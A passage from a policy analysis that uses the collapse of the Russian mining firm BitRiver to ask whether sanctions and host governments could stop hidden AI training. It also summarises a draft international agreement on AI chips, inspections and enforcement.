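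Russian mining grew instead. A year later, the country ranked second in the world with about 1 gigawatt of mining, according to a BitRiver estimate in ForkLog's *BitRiver* (2023). BitRiver's founder, Igor Runets, later told crypto.news that it had passed 2.5 gigawatts. He had reason to make the industry look healthy, but other data also suggest growth. The International Monetary Fund thought Russian miners might have earned 11% of the world's mining revenue in 2021. According to DL News' *More Russian Bitcoin miners risk exit as BitRiver crisis deepens*, they mined about 26,000 bitcoins in 2025, which is 16% of that year's new coins.

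BitRiver survived for years under sanctions. At one point it was using 533 MW and earning about $130 million a year. CryptoRank dates these figures to 2024 and DL News to 2025. The company collapsed in early 2026, when its machines reportedly stopped and Runets was under house arrest in a tax case.

The causes of BitRiver's collapse were mostly Russian. CoinShares' *BitRiver's bust and the emerging Russian crypto order* describes lawsuits that subsidiaries of the energy group En+ and the metals company Nornickel brought over unpaid electricity bills. Regional mining bans also prevented BitRiver from opening a 100 MW site in Buryatia. In July 2026, prosecutors charged its founder, Igor Runets, with a fraud of about 1 billion roubles (BFM.ru, *Основателю BitRiver Игорю Рунцу предъявили обвинение в мошенничестве на 1 млрд рублей*, 2026). In November, a bank applied to have him declared bankrupt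 over a debt of 773 million roubles (Kommersant, *ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца*, 2026).

Sanctions may have weakened BitRiver by driving away foreign clients. An executive at a cryptocurrency exchange told the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* that sanctions were one of several burdens on the company, DL News reported. But nobody has measured their effect, and the four-year delay suggests they are unlikely to be the main cause. State-linked firms such as Gazprom have since moved into mining. Western pressure may have made mining more attractive to the Russian state. RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom* argues that Russia had more reason to use its gas for mining once it could sell less of it abroad.

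The BitRiver case shows that sanctions on one operator are unlikely to stop an activity that the host government wants, but it is a poor test of what a broad coalition could do. The United States sanctioned one group of companies, and Chinese manufacturers could still sell machines to the group's competitors. If every major producer joined an embargo on AI chips, the lost supply would be much harder to replace.

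### Would the host act in its own interest?

Several governments eventually closed mines without outside pressure, but largely because of blackouts or, in Venezuela's case, a corruption scandal. A hidden training site is unlikely to cause either, so its host government may have less reason to close it. The 131 small islands that Parshall thinks could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would together draw about 3.4 MW, or 0.1% of Venezuela's power shortage in May 2026.

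The power company might even want to keep the customer, since a 6 MW site paying $0.10 per kWh would bring in about $5.3 million a year. Officials who let mining continue often had to ignore people who had lost power, which officials who ignored this site would not have to do.

A government might still act out of fear of the AI itself. Scher and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. A government that believed this would have a much stronger reason to search for hidden training than any government has had to search for unlicensed mining. It would probably welcome a tip from abroad about a private project on its territory.

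A host government that doesn't believe hidden AI training is dangerous may want the AI it produces. A powerful AI could bring military or economic advantages, whereas a cryptocurrency mine produces only coins, most of which go to its owner. A government that discovered a private AI project could also take it over. Five thousand seized H100s would be worth more to a state that wanted its own AI than a warehouse of old mining machines was to Abkhazia.

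The host's choice therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it believes the training is, and on what other countries would do if they found out. Outsiders can influence both, but no past case shows how a government would choose. Mining is a poor guide because no government has thought that a mine on its territory could threaten its survival or give it a lasting advantage over its rivals.

### What would happen to states that refuse to join?

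The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to pressure states into joining by restricting their access to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state that has not joined, and would need approval to sell it other advanced chips. Companies in that state could still rent AI chips over the internet from monitored data centres, but members could withdraw this access too. A state that joined could keep its chips and buy more, as long as it accepted monitoring.

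The draft encourages members to use their intelligence services to look for dangerous AI work in other countries, but does not require it. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because states would want to know anyway. If members found credible evidence, they would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to explain its target publicly and stop once the danger was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

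A state that left the agreement would still face restrictions. It would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build a superhuman AI, the other members could still attack. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, as North Korea showed when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

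The rules would be weakest against the most powerful members. An urgent inspection of a suspected site would need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A country would also face at most 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China would each gather their own intelligence on the other as well, which would be much harder to block.

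Outsiders also need to know where a site is before they can attack it. An attack can destroy a large data centre that appears on satellite images, but not a hundred islands at unknown addresses. A mistaken strike could hit a legal mine or an ordinary data centre, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a far worse conflict. Sanctions don't require an address, but other countries won't join in until they are convinced that the project exists. An informer or a gap in the chip records might provide enough evidence for sanctions long before anyone could find the building.
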